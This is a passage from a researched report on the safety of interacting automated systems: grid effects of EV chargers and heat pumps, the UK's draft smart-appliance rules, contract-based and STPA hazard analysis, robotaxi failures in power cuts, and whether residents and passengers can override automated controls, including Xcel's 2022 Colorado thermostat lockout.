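| Remedy | Works without a connection | Softens a national jump | Protects a local transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Staggered prices | Yes, with stored times | Partly | Only with a good mix on each street |
| Central scheduling | No, unless the device stores a schedule | Yes | Yes, if the scheduler knows the transformer's limit |
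| Local frequency response | Yes | Yes, once the frequency has moved | No |

Staggered prices give different households different cheap hours. Suppose a supplier divides the million chargers into ten equal groups that start half an hour apart. Each group adds 0.7 GW, and since charging takes two hours, no more than four groups overlap. The peak falls from 7 GW to 2.8 GW, and the last group finishes at half past six. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes within each group reduces the rise in demand to about 1.2 MW a second. Together, the two measures handle the national problem well without anyone controlling individual cars.

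They may still fail on a particular street, because most of the neighbours could belong to the same group. If 30 of the 40 cars on the invented street started charging together, the total load would be 270 kW, still above the transformer's limit. Varying the fee for using the network doesn't always help either. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* cites a German simulation of a rural network with a 250 kVA transformer, in which a varying fee did not lower the winter peaks.

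Central scheduling can do better because it can account for what each car needs. The million cars use 14 GWh a night, which is an average of 2 GW over seven hours. A scheduler that also accounted for transformer limits could prevent the cars on a street from overloading their local transformer. But households have to report when they need their cars, and the network company has to share its transformer data. The scheduler also adds a source of common-cause failure, since one wrong command can reach every car it manages. Each charger therefore needs a stored schedule and a random delay to fall back on if the service fails.

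With local frequency response, a charger measures the grid's frequency at its own socket and needs no outside message. It could, for example, reduce its power steadily as the frequency falls from 49.9 to 49.5 Hz. At 49.8 Hz, a million chargers would together have cut their demand by a quarter, or 1.75 GW. The response must be gradual because if every charger switched off at 49.8 Hz and back on at 49.9, they would all be reacting to the same signal and could make the frequency rise and fall repeatedly. Frequency is also nearly the same across the whole grid, so a charger cannot use it to detect an overload on one street.

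Every device should have a random delay because it is cheap and works even when communications fail. But having random delays is a poor reason to postpone local scheduling where many homes have chargers and heat pumps. In those areas, the network company must either coordinate the charging or install a bigger transformer.

### Where the draft appliance rules stand

The UK government plans to replace the charger regulations with *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, a draft that extends the random delay to heat pumps, storage heaters, hot water cylinders and home batteries. The delay remains up to ten minutes by default and can be extended to 30. Users can still cancel it, but it returns the next time the appliance runs, so they can no longer turn it off permanently.

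An appliance that loses its connection must still be able to do its main job, such as heating a room, and must notify the user if it can't. The preset off-peak hours for heating apply only to functions that don't immediately provide warmth or hot water, so they don't leave households cold in the early evening.

The delay doesn't apply while a load controller is directly controlling the appliance, because ten minutes is too long when the grid needs a response within a second. The load controller therefore has to prevent a jump in demand from the appliances it commands, including the rebound when it releases them. The draft lets it adjust the delay remotely, and the department intends to use the planned licence for load controllers to make sure these adjustments don't endanger the grid.

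The wording of this exception could delay local frequency response because, read literally, it covers only services that a load controller directly controls. A charger that reacted to the frequency by itself might have to wait up to ten minutes before reducing its power, and the emergency would be over by then. The final text could easily exempt such a response.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero proposes starting with advice rather than law on how appliances should restart after a power cut. When the power returns, an appliance managed by a company should cancel its old schedule, notify the company once it can, and wait for new instructions. Until they arrive, it should apply a random delay to anything it resumes. An unmanaged appliance should also restart after a random delay, but one that a person switches on by hand can start immediately.

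If only the communications fail, the appliance should carry on as before, both when the connection drops and when it returns. This prevents a network fault from causing thousands of appliances to change at once. But a heat pump that a load controller has switched off shouldn't stay off indefinitely, so the appliance needs to store an end time for each instruction. If all the instructions end at seven o'clock, the appliances will need the random delay again.

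The department hopes to make this advice legally binding in a second set of regulations from 2029. That is a long wait, because this is the one situation in which appliances may have to avoid straining the grid without help from any company. Manufacturers could include the restart behaviour in the products they are already redesigning for the first set.

The first set of regulations is behind schedule. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published the draft on 1 December 2025 and planned to put the regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026, but in July 2026 it expected to introduce them later in the year. The changes to the random delay for chargers take effect six months after ministers make the regulations. If ministers make them in December 2026, the changes will apply from June 2027 instead of late 2026 as planned. In August 2026, the department still gave 31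 December 2027 as the starting date for heating and batteries.

Even then, the rules will apply only to new appliances that manufacturers and importers put on the market. Replacements for faulty heating appliances and batteries are exempt until the end of 2029. Chargers and heat pumps last for many years, so the grid will have to cope with older models long after the rules begin, including chargers whose owners have permanently turned off the delay.

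## How can systems approved one by one be assured together?

A robotaxi, a home controller and a heat pump can each pass all their makers' tests and still fail together. Each maker tests its own product and assumes that the power, the networks, the traffic signals and other companies' machines will work normally. One power cut can make many of these assumptions false within minutes. Engineers have methods for finding such combined failures in advance, but they have tried them mainly on single products or on sites that, unlike a city, have one owner, such as a quarry.

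### What each approval leaves out

Every safety case relies on some things that it doesn't examine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists these for an example company, RobotCorp, including the internet, the wider network and the AI model that RobotCorp buys. Such lists are useful, but a robotaxi company, a charger manufacturer and a home-controller company could all list the same mobile network, and none of them would have shown what happens when that network fails.

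Current guidance has a similar gap. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain how to develop the safety case for one autonomous system. They expect developers to look for common-cause failures and consider how the system interacts with other machines, but they exclude the additional problems of several systems working together. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, also deals with one vehicle at a time.

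Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, explain that a fault may be harmless in the machine where it occurs, so the maker doesn't treat it as critical to safety. But if that machine passes wrong data to another, the second machine may have an accident. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, likewise argue that assurance often takes too narrow a view. Their example is an autonomous ship, which depends on ports and other services.

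Separate approvals can also make a joint failure look far too unlikely. If four suppliers each rely on something that fails on one evening in 100 (an invented figure), multiplying these rates suggests that all four will fail together on one evening in 100 million. But a single power cut could cause all four failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore warns against pooling evidence without considering common-cause failures.

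### Contracts between components

Under an assume-guarantee contract (A, G), a component guarantees G provided that A holds. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run of the system satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G, meaning that G is true or A is false.

Suppose each of n components has a contract (Aᵢ, Gᵢ), meaning that component i guarantees Gᵢ if assumption Aᵢ holds, and E describes what their surroundings reliably provide. The combination is sound only if, for every component i, E and the other components' guarantees together imply Aᵢ.

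The following contracts, with invented numbers, describe a robotaxi and its remote assistance:

- Car: if an answer arrives within ten seconds (A₁), the car clears a dark junction within 30 seconds (G₁).
- Remote assistance: if the fleet sends at most 100 requests a minute (A₂), every answer arrives within ten seconds (G₂).

G₂ ensures that assumption A₁ holds, but nothing ensures that A₂ does. If 800 cars each ask for help at a dark traffic signal every two minutes, they send 400 requests a minute and the answers arrive late. The request rate violates A₂ and the late answers violate A₁, so neither contract has been broken even though the junctions are blocked.

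Limiting each car to one request every eight minutes would bring the average down to 100 a minute, but it wouldn't guarantee A₂, because all 800 cars could send their requests in the minute after a power cut. A better fix is to change the car so that it clears the junction by itself if no answer arrives within ten seconds. The car then no longer depends on A₁, and a slow answer delays it by ten seconds.

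Assumptions can also be circular. Remote staff answer quickly as long as cars seldom request help, and cars seldom request help as long as quick answers keep the streets clear. Engineers can accept this circularity if both conditions hold at the start and each keeps the other true from one moment to the next. A power cut breaks the circle from outside by making cars request help more often, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

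*ScenicProver* also calculates the probability that a run satisfies a contract. This figure can be misleadingly high because a run also satisfies the contract when the assumption A fails. If A fails on 3% of evenings and the guarantee G holds on 99% of the others, the system satisfies the contract on about 99% of evenings, but G may hold on only 96%.

Passerone, Cancila and colleagues (2019), in *A Methodology for the Design of Safety-Compliant and Secure Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote contracts for a platoon, a line of cars that drive close together and exchange signals. When the leading car detects an obstacle, it sends an alarm down the line. Under these contracts, each message takes at most 100 milliseconds, provided the Wi-Fi is always available. By writing down this condition, the engineers saw that the Wi-Fi would also have to work in emergencies. If communication fails,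 each car can still brake using its own sensors.

The researchers checked their contracts in an animated simulation and built the system on model cars. All the cars belonged to one organisation, so the contracts were easier to agree on than they would be among competitors.

The tools for working with contracts are improving. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) cites Pacti, a tool published in 2025, and a 2026 paper that used contracts to explore early aerospace designs. Getting the assumptions right remains difficult. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They describe an assumption as what allows a result proved on a model to apply to the real machine. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form,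 and that assumptions about sensing and perception are often too vague.

### Searching for unsafe commands

Contracts help engineers check assumptions that somebody has written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, helps them find the missing ones. It looks for unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps:

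1. Losses and hazards: analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as a death. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Control structure: they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Unsafe control actions: for each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, present, badly timed, or too long or short.
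4. Causal scenarios: they work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

A controller often gives an unsafe command because its information is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during landing. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer switched off the thruster in mid-air and the craft crashed.

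Engineers have used STPA in aviation, rail, defence and autonomous driving, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). *Architecture and Platform for Safe Cyber-Physical Home System* (Yang, 2020) adapted it to home temperature controllers. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that studies of automated driving have mostly covered specific functional modules. Analysing cars, homes and the electricity supply together therefore goes well beyond normal practice.

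### One power cut, analysed as a whole

This example and its numbers are invented. On a cold evening, a district with 10,000 heat pumps loses power from six until eight. Its traffic signals go dark, robotaxis start sending requests for help and home controllers go offline. The mobile phone masts' batteries last just over two hours. The district's supply equipment can carry 15 MW.

The losses to prevent are death or injury, late emergency help and a long period without heating. Three hazards could lead to them:

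- Stopped cars block a street that emergency or repair crews need.
- The heating stays low in an occupied home.
- The district draws more power than its supply equipment can carry.

In the control structure, the robotaxi company directs its cars and the home controllers operate locks and heating. The load controller adjusts the heat pumps, and the network company switches the district's supply on and off. Each company receives information about its own equipment but sends nothing to the others.

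| Controller | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Waits in a dark junction for an answer | Too many cars ask at once | Clear the junction without an answer |
| Robotaxi company | Sends cars back into the district at 8:05 | The signals have worked for five minutes | Wait until the network company confirms a stable supply |
| Home controller | Turns the heating down while people are at home | It restarts before the Wi-Fi and detects no phones | Treat the home as occupied until the Wi-Fi returns |
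| Load controller | Lets every heat pump restart at full power | It has lost contact with them | Store a restart limit in each heat pump |
| Network company | Reconnects every home at once | It expects the same demand as before the cut | Plan for cold homes and reconnect in stages |

The home controller makes the same kind of error as the spacecraft's computer. It is working correctly, but it registers the house as empty because a Wi-Fi signal is missing.

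The timing connects the other rows. Now that every house is cold, the heat pumps need 20 MW, twice as much as before the cut. Random delays spread their restart evenly over ten minutes. Ignoring other demand, the load passes 15 MW after seven and a half minutes, and the protection equipment cuts the power again. The delays only postponed this second failure, and by then the robotaxi company has sent its cars back because the signals had worked for five minutes and the supply seemed stable.

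The second cut could be worse than the first because the masts' batteries are nearly empty, so the cars may soon be unable to reach remote assistance at all. If a car blocks a repair crew, the homes will get even colder and the heat pumps will need to run at full power for longer once the supply returns.

The robotaxi company might well have planned for power cuts, but it would have had little reason to study the restart delays of heat pumps. Once somebody notices the connection, the remedies are fairly simple. A stored limit averaging 1.4 kW per heat pump would keep the total at 14 MW, although the homes would take about five hours to recover the missing heat. The network company could also message the robotaxi company to say when to return.

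STPA's diagram would not have revealed all of this, because an empty battery and a car standing in front of a repair crew are not commands. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for causal scenarios that helps reviewers find gaps, but analysts also need a list of what the systems share, including batteries and streets.

### What a quarry showed

Researchers tested this kind of analysis on Volvo's experimental quarry in Sweden. Driverless electric haulers carried rock between two crushers, while people drove an excavator and a wheel loader nearby. A central server assigned each hauler its missions, and an operator supervised the site from a control room.

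Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, describe the resulting method, SafeSoS, in guidance published by the University of York. It describes a group of systems at three levels:

- The macro level covers the whole site, including its boundary, its weather and anyone who might enter, such as a rescue team.
- The meso level covers how the machines, servers and people communicate and depend on each other.
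- The micro level covers the relevant details of one machine, such as how it carries out a site-wide emergency stop.

Analysts then go through each level with prompts called guidewords. NO might mean that a stop command never arrives, LATE that a hauler reports its position too slowly, and MORE that there are more haulers than the plan allowed for. Baumgart and colleagues added INCORRECT for messages that arrive on time but contain the wrong route. They report that they used the analysis to identify risks they might otherwise have missed, including some that arise when a worker with a handheld remote control takes over a hauler from the server.

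In the hypothetical power cut, applying the guideword NO to the masts' electricity supply would lead analysts to ask how long the batteries last. But guidewords depend on people asking the right questions, so analysts cannot use them to show that an analysis is complete.

The University of York's *SUCCESS* (2020), the final report on the quarry project, also describes a test of STPA. The method found hazards in the messages between machines, but the researchers could not derive hazards involving shared resources or machines being too close together from the control diagram. It would also have taken the analysts a huge effort to revise the diagram and repeat the search for unsafe commands each time somebody added a machine or changed a route. A quarry's layout can change from one day to the next, and city traffic changes much faster.

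### Simulation, monitoring and rehearsal

Joint simulation lets engineers try dangerous combinations without hurting anyone. The quarry researchers simulated two haulers in three situations. In the first, both haulers received the right missions and finished without trouble. In the second, one hauler received a wrong section of route, found an unplanned way round and finished late. It hit nothing, but it could have hit people working on that route. In the third, a different wrong section sent one hauler towards the other at high speed, and they collided. The haulers had collision avoidance but not enough time to brake.

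This is good evidence that one wrong mission can defeat a safety feature that works in other situations, but it doesn't show how often such a mission would occur. A simulation also covers only what its builders include. A joint model of the power cut would predict the second failure only if it contained both the heat pumps' random delays and the robotaxi company's rule for returning.

Run-time monitoring checks assumptions while the systems operate. The quarry team attached contracts to the safety case, compared them with measured values, and updated the contracts and the safety case when those values changed. The measurements came from simulators, so the project showed that the software could do this but not that it would make a working quarry safer.

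A monitor could warn a robotaxi company when requests reach 70 a minute, well below the limit of 100, but the warning might come too late after a sudden power cut. Monitoring would work better for the mast batteries, because they take two hours to run down, giving companies time to withdraw their cars.

Emergency exercises test whether people know whom to call and whether anyone answers. North American electricity companies rehearse grid emergencies together every two years in an exercise called GridEx. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to rehearse their emergency plans too. In December 2025, Waymo's hotline kept the city's dispatchers on hold, a problem that a rehearsal with a few dozen calls would probably have revealed.

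Such a rehearsal should include the network company and at least one load controller, and should continue after the power returns, because the constructed case suggests that restoring power can be more dangerous than the original cut. But a city can't turn off a whole district's electricity for practice, so an exercise tests the organisations much better than the equipment.

### Where the methods struggle

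In a city, nobody is responsible for the whole system. The *STPA Handbook* recommends drawing the system boundary around the parts that the system's designers can control to some degree. In the quarry, that boundary includes nearly everything. Baumgart and colleagues distinguish "directed" groups of systems, which have a central coordinator, from "virtual" ones, which have no central management or agreed purpose. The quarry is directed, while the district in the power cut is close to virtual.

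The handbook uses air traffic to show why coordination matters. If every airline chose its own flight times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic control prevents this by managing all flights together, but robotaxis and heat pumps have no equivalent.

Companies also keep their designs secret. Contracts let a company publish its assumptions and guarantees without revealing how its software works. But it must still publish the relevant figures, and robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars request help. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can check an assumption such as A₂.

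Frequent updates can make an analysis out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a system's owner may not control updates to the AI model inside it. With contracts, the other companies don't need to redo their analyses if an updated component still meets its guarantee under the same assumptions. But an update can change something the contract doesn't cover. A new release might still meet G₁ but make robotaxis request help twice as often, overloading the remote staff.

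There are also too many possible combinations to test directly. Twenty components that can each be working, degraded or failed have about 3.5 billion combinations of states. Testing every pair of faults takes only 760 cases, but the constructed power cut involved more than two problems. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system such as an autonomous-vehicle ecosystem, and that developers lack good ways to prioritise them.

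Starting with shared causes is more practical. If all 20 components depend on the same four services (electricity, the mobile network, a cloud service and traffic signals), there are only 16 combinations of working and failed services. Analysts can study each in detail, including what happens when a service returns or fails again. They still need to look for faults that spread without a shared service failing, like the wrong mission in the quarry.

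### Reducing what needs joint analysis

Engineers can also design systems so that fewer combinations matter. They can give each system a narrow interface that accepts only a few well-defined messages from outside, and they can make each system behave safely without any messages. For example, if a robotaxi can clear a dark junction by itself, analysts don't need to consider every possible delay in remote assistance. Similarly, the robotaxi company doesn't need to know how heat pumps restart if each one limits how much power it draws after a power cut.

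This is a convincing answer to much of the problem, and it works even if competing companies never share their designs. The platoon's cars follow the same principle when the Wi-Fi fails and they brake using their own sensors.

The quarry collision shows that a machine's own safety features are not enough without safeguards in its interface with other systems. The hauler had collision avoidance, but it accepted any route the server sent. It would have been safer if it could have rejected a route that led towards another machine.

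Even well-designed systems share limited space and capacity. For example, 80 robotaxis can each pull over safely and together fill the kerbs on the way to a hospital. Joint analysis should therefore focus on streets, electricity supply, communications and the staff who answer calls. The companies could begin by publishing what each assumes about these four things during a power cut and in the first hour after it ends.

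## Can the people served see, refuse and override what is done?

When the companies' own measures fail, the last safeguard is often a person who notices the problem and stops it. Residents can usually stop what their appliances are doing, though a contract may remove that right in an emergency. Passengers can ask a robotaxi to pull over but can't order it to drive away from danger. People in the street can do little except call the company.

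A control is usable if it passes four tests:

- Notice: the person knows that the system is doing something.
- Understanding: the person knows why, well enough to judge whether to interfere.
- Time: the person can stop it before it does harm.
- Refusal: the person doesn't lose an essential service, such as cooling or a way home, by saying no.

It needs to pass all four tests, because a heat pump's override button is no use to someone who thinks it has broken down or who would lose their heating by pressing the button.

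### The Colorado lockout

Xcel Energy supplies electricity to about 1.3 million customers in Colorado. Those who join its AC Rewards scheme let the company raise their thermostat settings on hot afternoons, so their air conditioners use less power. They get a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. On 30 August 2022, temperatures were above 90°F (32°C) and air conditioners were in heavy use when an unexpected outage in Pueblo left the grid short of power.

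Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Tony Talarico, in the Denver suburb of Arvada, tried to turn up the air conditioning and saw a message that an "energy emergency" had locked the setting, which stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). According to the broadcaster WPXI (2022), the scheme had 22,000 members, so apparently nobody enrolled in Colorado could opt out. KNSI (2022) reports about 45,600 members, but that figure covers every state.

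The terms allowed the lockout. WPXI reports that customers could opt out of an ordinary event at any time, but not in rare system emergencies. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, told Denver7 that customers had joined voluntarily for the incentives and agreed to give up some control. He said the event was briefly a bit uncomfortable but very helpful, and was the first in six years that customers couldn't override.

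The thermostats displayed a message, so customers who looked at them knew what was happening, but they couldn't stop it that afternoon. They had been free not to join, so Romine's defence depends on whether they had understood what they were agreeing to. Talarico didn't know that the company could lock the thermostat. He was in his partner's home and may never have seen the terms. Children, guests and lodgers are often in the same position, because one person signs up and everyone in the house is affected.

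Xcel already had evidence that its customers knew little about the scheme. The consultancy Guidehouse had evaluated the 2020 season, and its findings appear with Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Xcel called 15 events that summer, each raising thermostat settings by 4°F for four or six hours. Customers generally learned of an event only once it had begun, from the thermostat or the change in temperature. New members expected advance notice by app or email, but Xcel sent none by email.

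In surveys after three of the events, 20% of respondents on average said they had opted out. Among those who knew about the event, 44% said they had. If everyone who opted out knew about it, only about 45% of respondents knew (0.20 ÷ 0.44). People couldn't reliably tell from their comfort whether an event had happened, either. Guidehouse also surveyed 83 customers when there had been no event, and nearly half reported a change in comfort.

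Guidehouse advised Xcel to explain why it called events and how often, but also to promote "customer control of devices" in its marketing. Xcel posted that advice in April 2022, four months before the lockout. In August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page for Minnesota customers promised that they could "opt out of any event, any time". The same promise would have been false in Colorado on one day in six years, the day of the lockout, when being able to opt out mattered most.

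### How often people say no

Most people do not override an ordinary demand response event. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), a report from NRECA, the association of American electricity co-operatives, describes a pilot with opt-out rates of 13% for summer events and 6% for winter events. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* studied 403 thermostats in a Californian scheme in 2019 and found that about 15% of participants left each event, regardless of its length.

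Low override rates don't necessarily mean people are content. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Automation* that utilities routinely remove customers who opt out often, which probably lowers the measured rates. People also can't refuse an event they haven't noticed. All these figures come from heating and cooling, where residents can feel the effect within hours. A driver may not discover until morning that the car hasn't charged, so a low override rate for chargers would be weaker evidence of consent.

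More notifications do not always help. Bourg and colleagues tested 75 thermostats in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. In one season their software sent a new setting every hour, and participants received up to seven notifications during each event. No thermostat completed all of its instructions on any day of that test. The researchers attributed this to the frequent changes, which probably tired and annoyed people. A single message beforehand giving the start and end times would probably have been more useful.

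Overrides can reduce the benefit to the grid by a larger proportion than the share of participants who opt out. In the study of 403 thermostats, only 15% of participants left each event, but overrides reduced the scheme's contribution to a reliable electricity supply from an estimated 34% to 25%, a loss of about a quarter. One likely reason is that an air conditioner works harder than usual to bring a warm house back to its old temperature. In the tests by Bourg and colleagues, people who opted out also tended to set their thermostats about a degree cooler than before the event.

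### Understanding a house that acts by itself

Someone who has written a home's automation rules can still fail to predict what those rules will do. *The House That Saves Me* (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025) reports that trigger-action rules rarely work correctly on the first try. Student volunteers studied by Nguyen and colleagues also made mistakes when setting up ready-made apps. Henkel and colleagues describe a tool by Coppers and colleagues that simulates the house to predict which rules will run. People who tried it understood their homes better and trusted them more, though the extra trust is a benefit only if the predictions are right.

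People most need to understand what a system is doing when they have little time to think. Henkel and colleagues tested 48 people, mostly students and all aged 18 to 32, in a small experimental house at the Technical University of Darmstadt. While they sorted coloured cubes, the house gave simulated warnings of a nearby gas leak, intense heat, a power failure and dry soil in a flower pot. One group had to carry out the recommended actions themselves. For a second group, the house explained what it was going to do and did it 30 seconds later unless the person pressed a button. For the third group, the house acted at once, and in most cases the person could press the button to stop or undo the action.

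Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life, but 37 of the 48 didn't want the house to act entirely on its own even then. Their sense of control seems to have depended on whether they agreed with the action. In the gas leak, when the house closed its doors and windows, people felt more in control if it acted at once than if it waited 30 seconds. In the heat, when it opened them, people felt more in control with the delay. Both groups had a cancel button for both warnings. Residents' reports of feeling in control are therefore poor evidence that they could stop the system if they needed to.

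In a second study, 16 people aged 19 to 67 watched videos of the same warnings and discussed them. Several had good reasons to object to the house's actions. Opening the windows in a heatwave could let in hotter air or a burglar, and turning off the lights in a power failure could cause a fall. Eight preferred a timer they could cancel, five wanted the house to ask first, and three couldn't choose. One person who preferred the timer pointed out that somebody unconscious in a fire can't consent. A parent wondered what would happen if their seven-year-old son answered.

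The median delay people wanted was 7.5 seconds before closing the windows in a suspected fire, two minutes before turning on sprinklers, and 24 hours before ordering a new air filter. Some wanted the sprinklers on immediately, while others would wait up to 15 minutes to avoid water damage from a false alarm.

These are opinions from a small group about fires they had not experienced, and two minutes is a long time in a real fire. The general pattern still makes sense as a design rule. A house should act quickly when the danger is urgent and the action is easy to undo, like closing a window. It should wait for a person when the action is costly and delay does little harm. Sprinklers are difficult because the danger is high and a mistake is costly, so the better remedy is a more reliable fire detector.

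### What a passenger's buttons do

A robotaxi's stop button lets a passenger request an early end to the trip, and a help button opens a call to the company's staff. After a stop request, the automated driving system determines when and where to stop, and the car keeps driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. This is sensible in fast traffic, but the passenger needs to know that it is happening. A screen showing where the car will stop, and roughly when, would prevent some people from pressing the button again or opening a door.

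Getting out is the last resort, and it is worth little in the middle lane of an elevated road, as passengers in Wuhan found.

A stop button is also meant for dangers that come from the car's movement. In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo car late at night in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026) relates his account in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. Watson knew what was happening but had no control that would help. For about ten minutes, as the attackers shattered the windscreen, he couldn't sound the horn or get staff to move the car.

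Waymo would be wrong to give passengers a button that forces the car to drive on, because the car may have stopped for someone in front of it and a frightened passenger could make it run that person over. But letting passengers sound the horn would have hurt nobody, and the software could respond to a report of an attack by looking for a clear way out, including in reverse.

Watson has also been unable to find out what the car recorded. Waymo refused to release the video, saying that he had given no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police can't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wants to press charges over its damaged car. A passenger should have access to the record of his own trip, at least when somebody has attacked him during it.

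### People in the street and emergency crews

Bystanders have the weakest position. They haven't signed up for the service, they have no app, and they often can't tell whether a stationary robotaxi is waiting, broken or about to move. They can't refuse the service, because the cars are on their streets whether they use them or not. In March 2026 a Waymo car froze across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Futurism reports that the ambulance driver had to reverse and take another route.

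Police and firefighters can do more. They can get into the driver's seat, disengage the automated driving system with the company's help, and drive the car away manually. The officer who did this during a shooting took about a minute and a half.

San Francisco's officials object to how often they need this control, not to having it. At the city's hearing on the December 2025 power cut, the emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said that her crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, which she called untenable. On the night of the power cut, police helped clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections by calling the company or a tow truck, or by moving the cars themselves. Waymo's Sam Cooper replied that the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's emergency workers through an online course. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, answered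 that this amounted to training them to keep doing Waymo's work.

Waymo says emergency crews asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it doesn't want this to become the default. Crews need manual control because a firefighter facing a blocked street can't wait for a recovery truck. Waymo's reluctance is also reasonable, because an officer moving a robotaxi is unavailable for other work, usually when the city is short of officers.

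The phone call may take longer than the driving. If a patrol had to move ten cars at a minute and a half each, the job would take 15 minutes, or 65 if the officers also waited five minutes on the phone for each car. A way to disengage the car without a call would help crews most, but it would need to be protected against thieves, perhaps with a key or code that only emergency services hold.

The public can't have such control, since a company can't let every annoyed driver move its cars. The city has to protect the public instead. Mayor Daniel Lurie has asked Waymo for more "operational transparency" and for proof that its cars can cope with major events before it deploys them at those events.

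### When stopping does harm

The case against easy overrides is that one person's refusal can hurt others. If a robotaxi's stop button braked the car immediately, a drunk or panicking passenger could strand it in a fast lane, where other vehicles might hit it. In a house, a resident who mistakes a gas warning for a false alarm could reopen the windows. Britain already requires electric car chargers to block overrides that might endanger someone.

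If too many homes opt out of load control during a shortage, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The grid operator may have to cut power to whole districts, including people who depend on medical equipment. Losing lights, lifts and air conditioning is far worse than the warm living room a household avoids by opting out.

A steady rate of refusal is easy to allow for. If 15% of homes always opt out, the company can get the same reduction by enrolling about 18% more homes (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). A sudden rise is dangerous, and it could happen because everyone is in the same heatwave and hears the same news. The evidence on this is mixed. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 American households, found that indoor and outdoor temperatures, housing type and past overrides all influence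 whether a household overrides. But in the 63 Californian homes, opt-outs stayed steady as the weather got hotter. Neither result shows what people would do in a real emergency if they could choose.

The power Xcel gained by blocking overrides was probably modest for a measure that overruled every household in the scheme. Bourg and colleagues give an average reduction of 0.54 kW per home for earlier Californian schemes, and the pilot described by NRECA achieved 0.94 kW in summer. At those rates, 22,000 homes would save between 12 and 21 MW. If allowing overrides would have lost 15 to 25% of that, blocking them preserved about 2 to 5 MW, roughly the output of one large wind turbine. This is a crude estimate, and more people might have opted out on such a hot day. A few megawatts can also matter when a grid has no reserve left.

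### Locking, pricing or delaying

A lock gives the grid operator the most certainty, but the company can't know who is ill or whose baby is too hot. At the very least, the lock should end automatically when a home reaches a set temperature. Guidehouse suggested in 2021 that Xcel Energy consider such a threshold if it didn't have one. The threshold would also help identify homes that are hot for reasons other than the lock. If a room is at 88°F and its thermostat is locked at 79°F, the air conditioner should already be running, and a lower setting wouldn't cool the room any faster. Either the hottest homes in Colorado had higher settings or their air conditioners couldn't keep up. Bourg and colleagues could have blocked overrides on one of their two thermostat brands but didn't.

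Pricing leaves the decision with the resident. Under Google's terms for its Rush Hour Rewards scheme in British Columbia, residents can end an event by turning the thermostat, but they may lose the reward.

In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty describe a scheme run by Sacramento's municipal utility. All of its more than 30,000 participants can override any event. Several hundred of them also pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, in return for a 2-cent discount during most other summer hours. For these customers, running a 3 kW central air conditioner continuously during an event would add $1.50 an hour, or $90 over a summer with the maximum of 15 four-hour events.

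The customers with the surcharge reduced their consumption more than the others, but Liddell and colleagues warn that the price may not be the reason. Until 2026 the utility recruited only people whose existing habits made them likely to save money under this tariff. The same selection makes it hard to know how poorer households would cope. A $1.50 surcharge that some families would ignore might lead others to endure a dangerously hot afternoon. A few free overrides each summer, and an exemption for medical need, would reduce that risk with little effect on the grid.

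Delaying an override works best when the danger comes from many people acting at once. If many homes overrode an event together, a random delay like the one in British car chargers would make the jump in demand more gradual, and hardly anyone would notice the wait. But a delay can't make up for a shortage of electricity. In a robotaxi, a short delay before stopping is the right default, because the car can use it to leave the traffic lane.

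For household energy, it is probably best to let customers override ordinary events at a price, and to lock the controls only for those who have separately agreed to it. Xcel could have offered its usual $25 a year to people who wanted to keep control and a larger payment to those willing to give it up in an emergency. Everyone who took the larger payment would have known that a lock was possible, and Talarico's partner could have turned that offer down.

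## Who must answer for failures, and what can regulators require?

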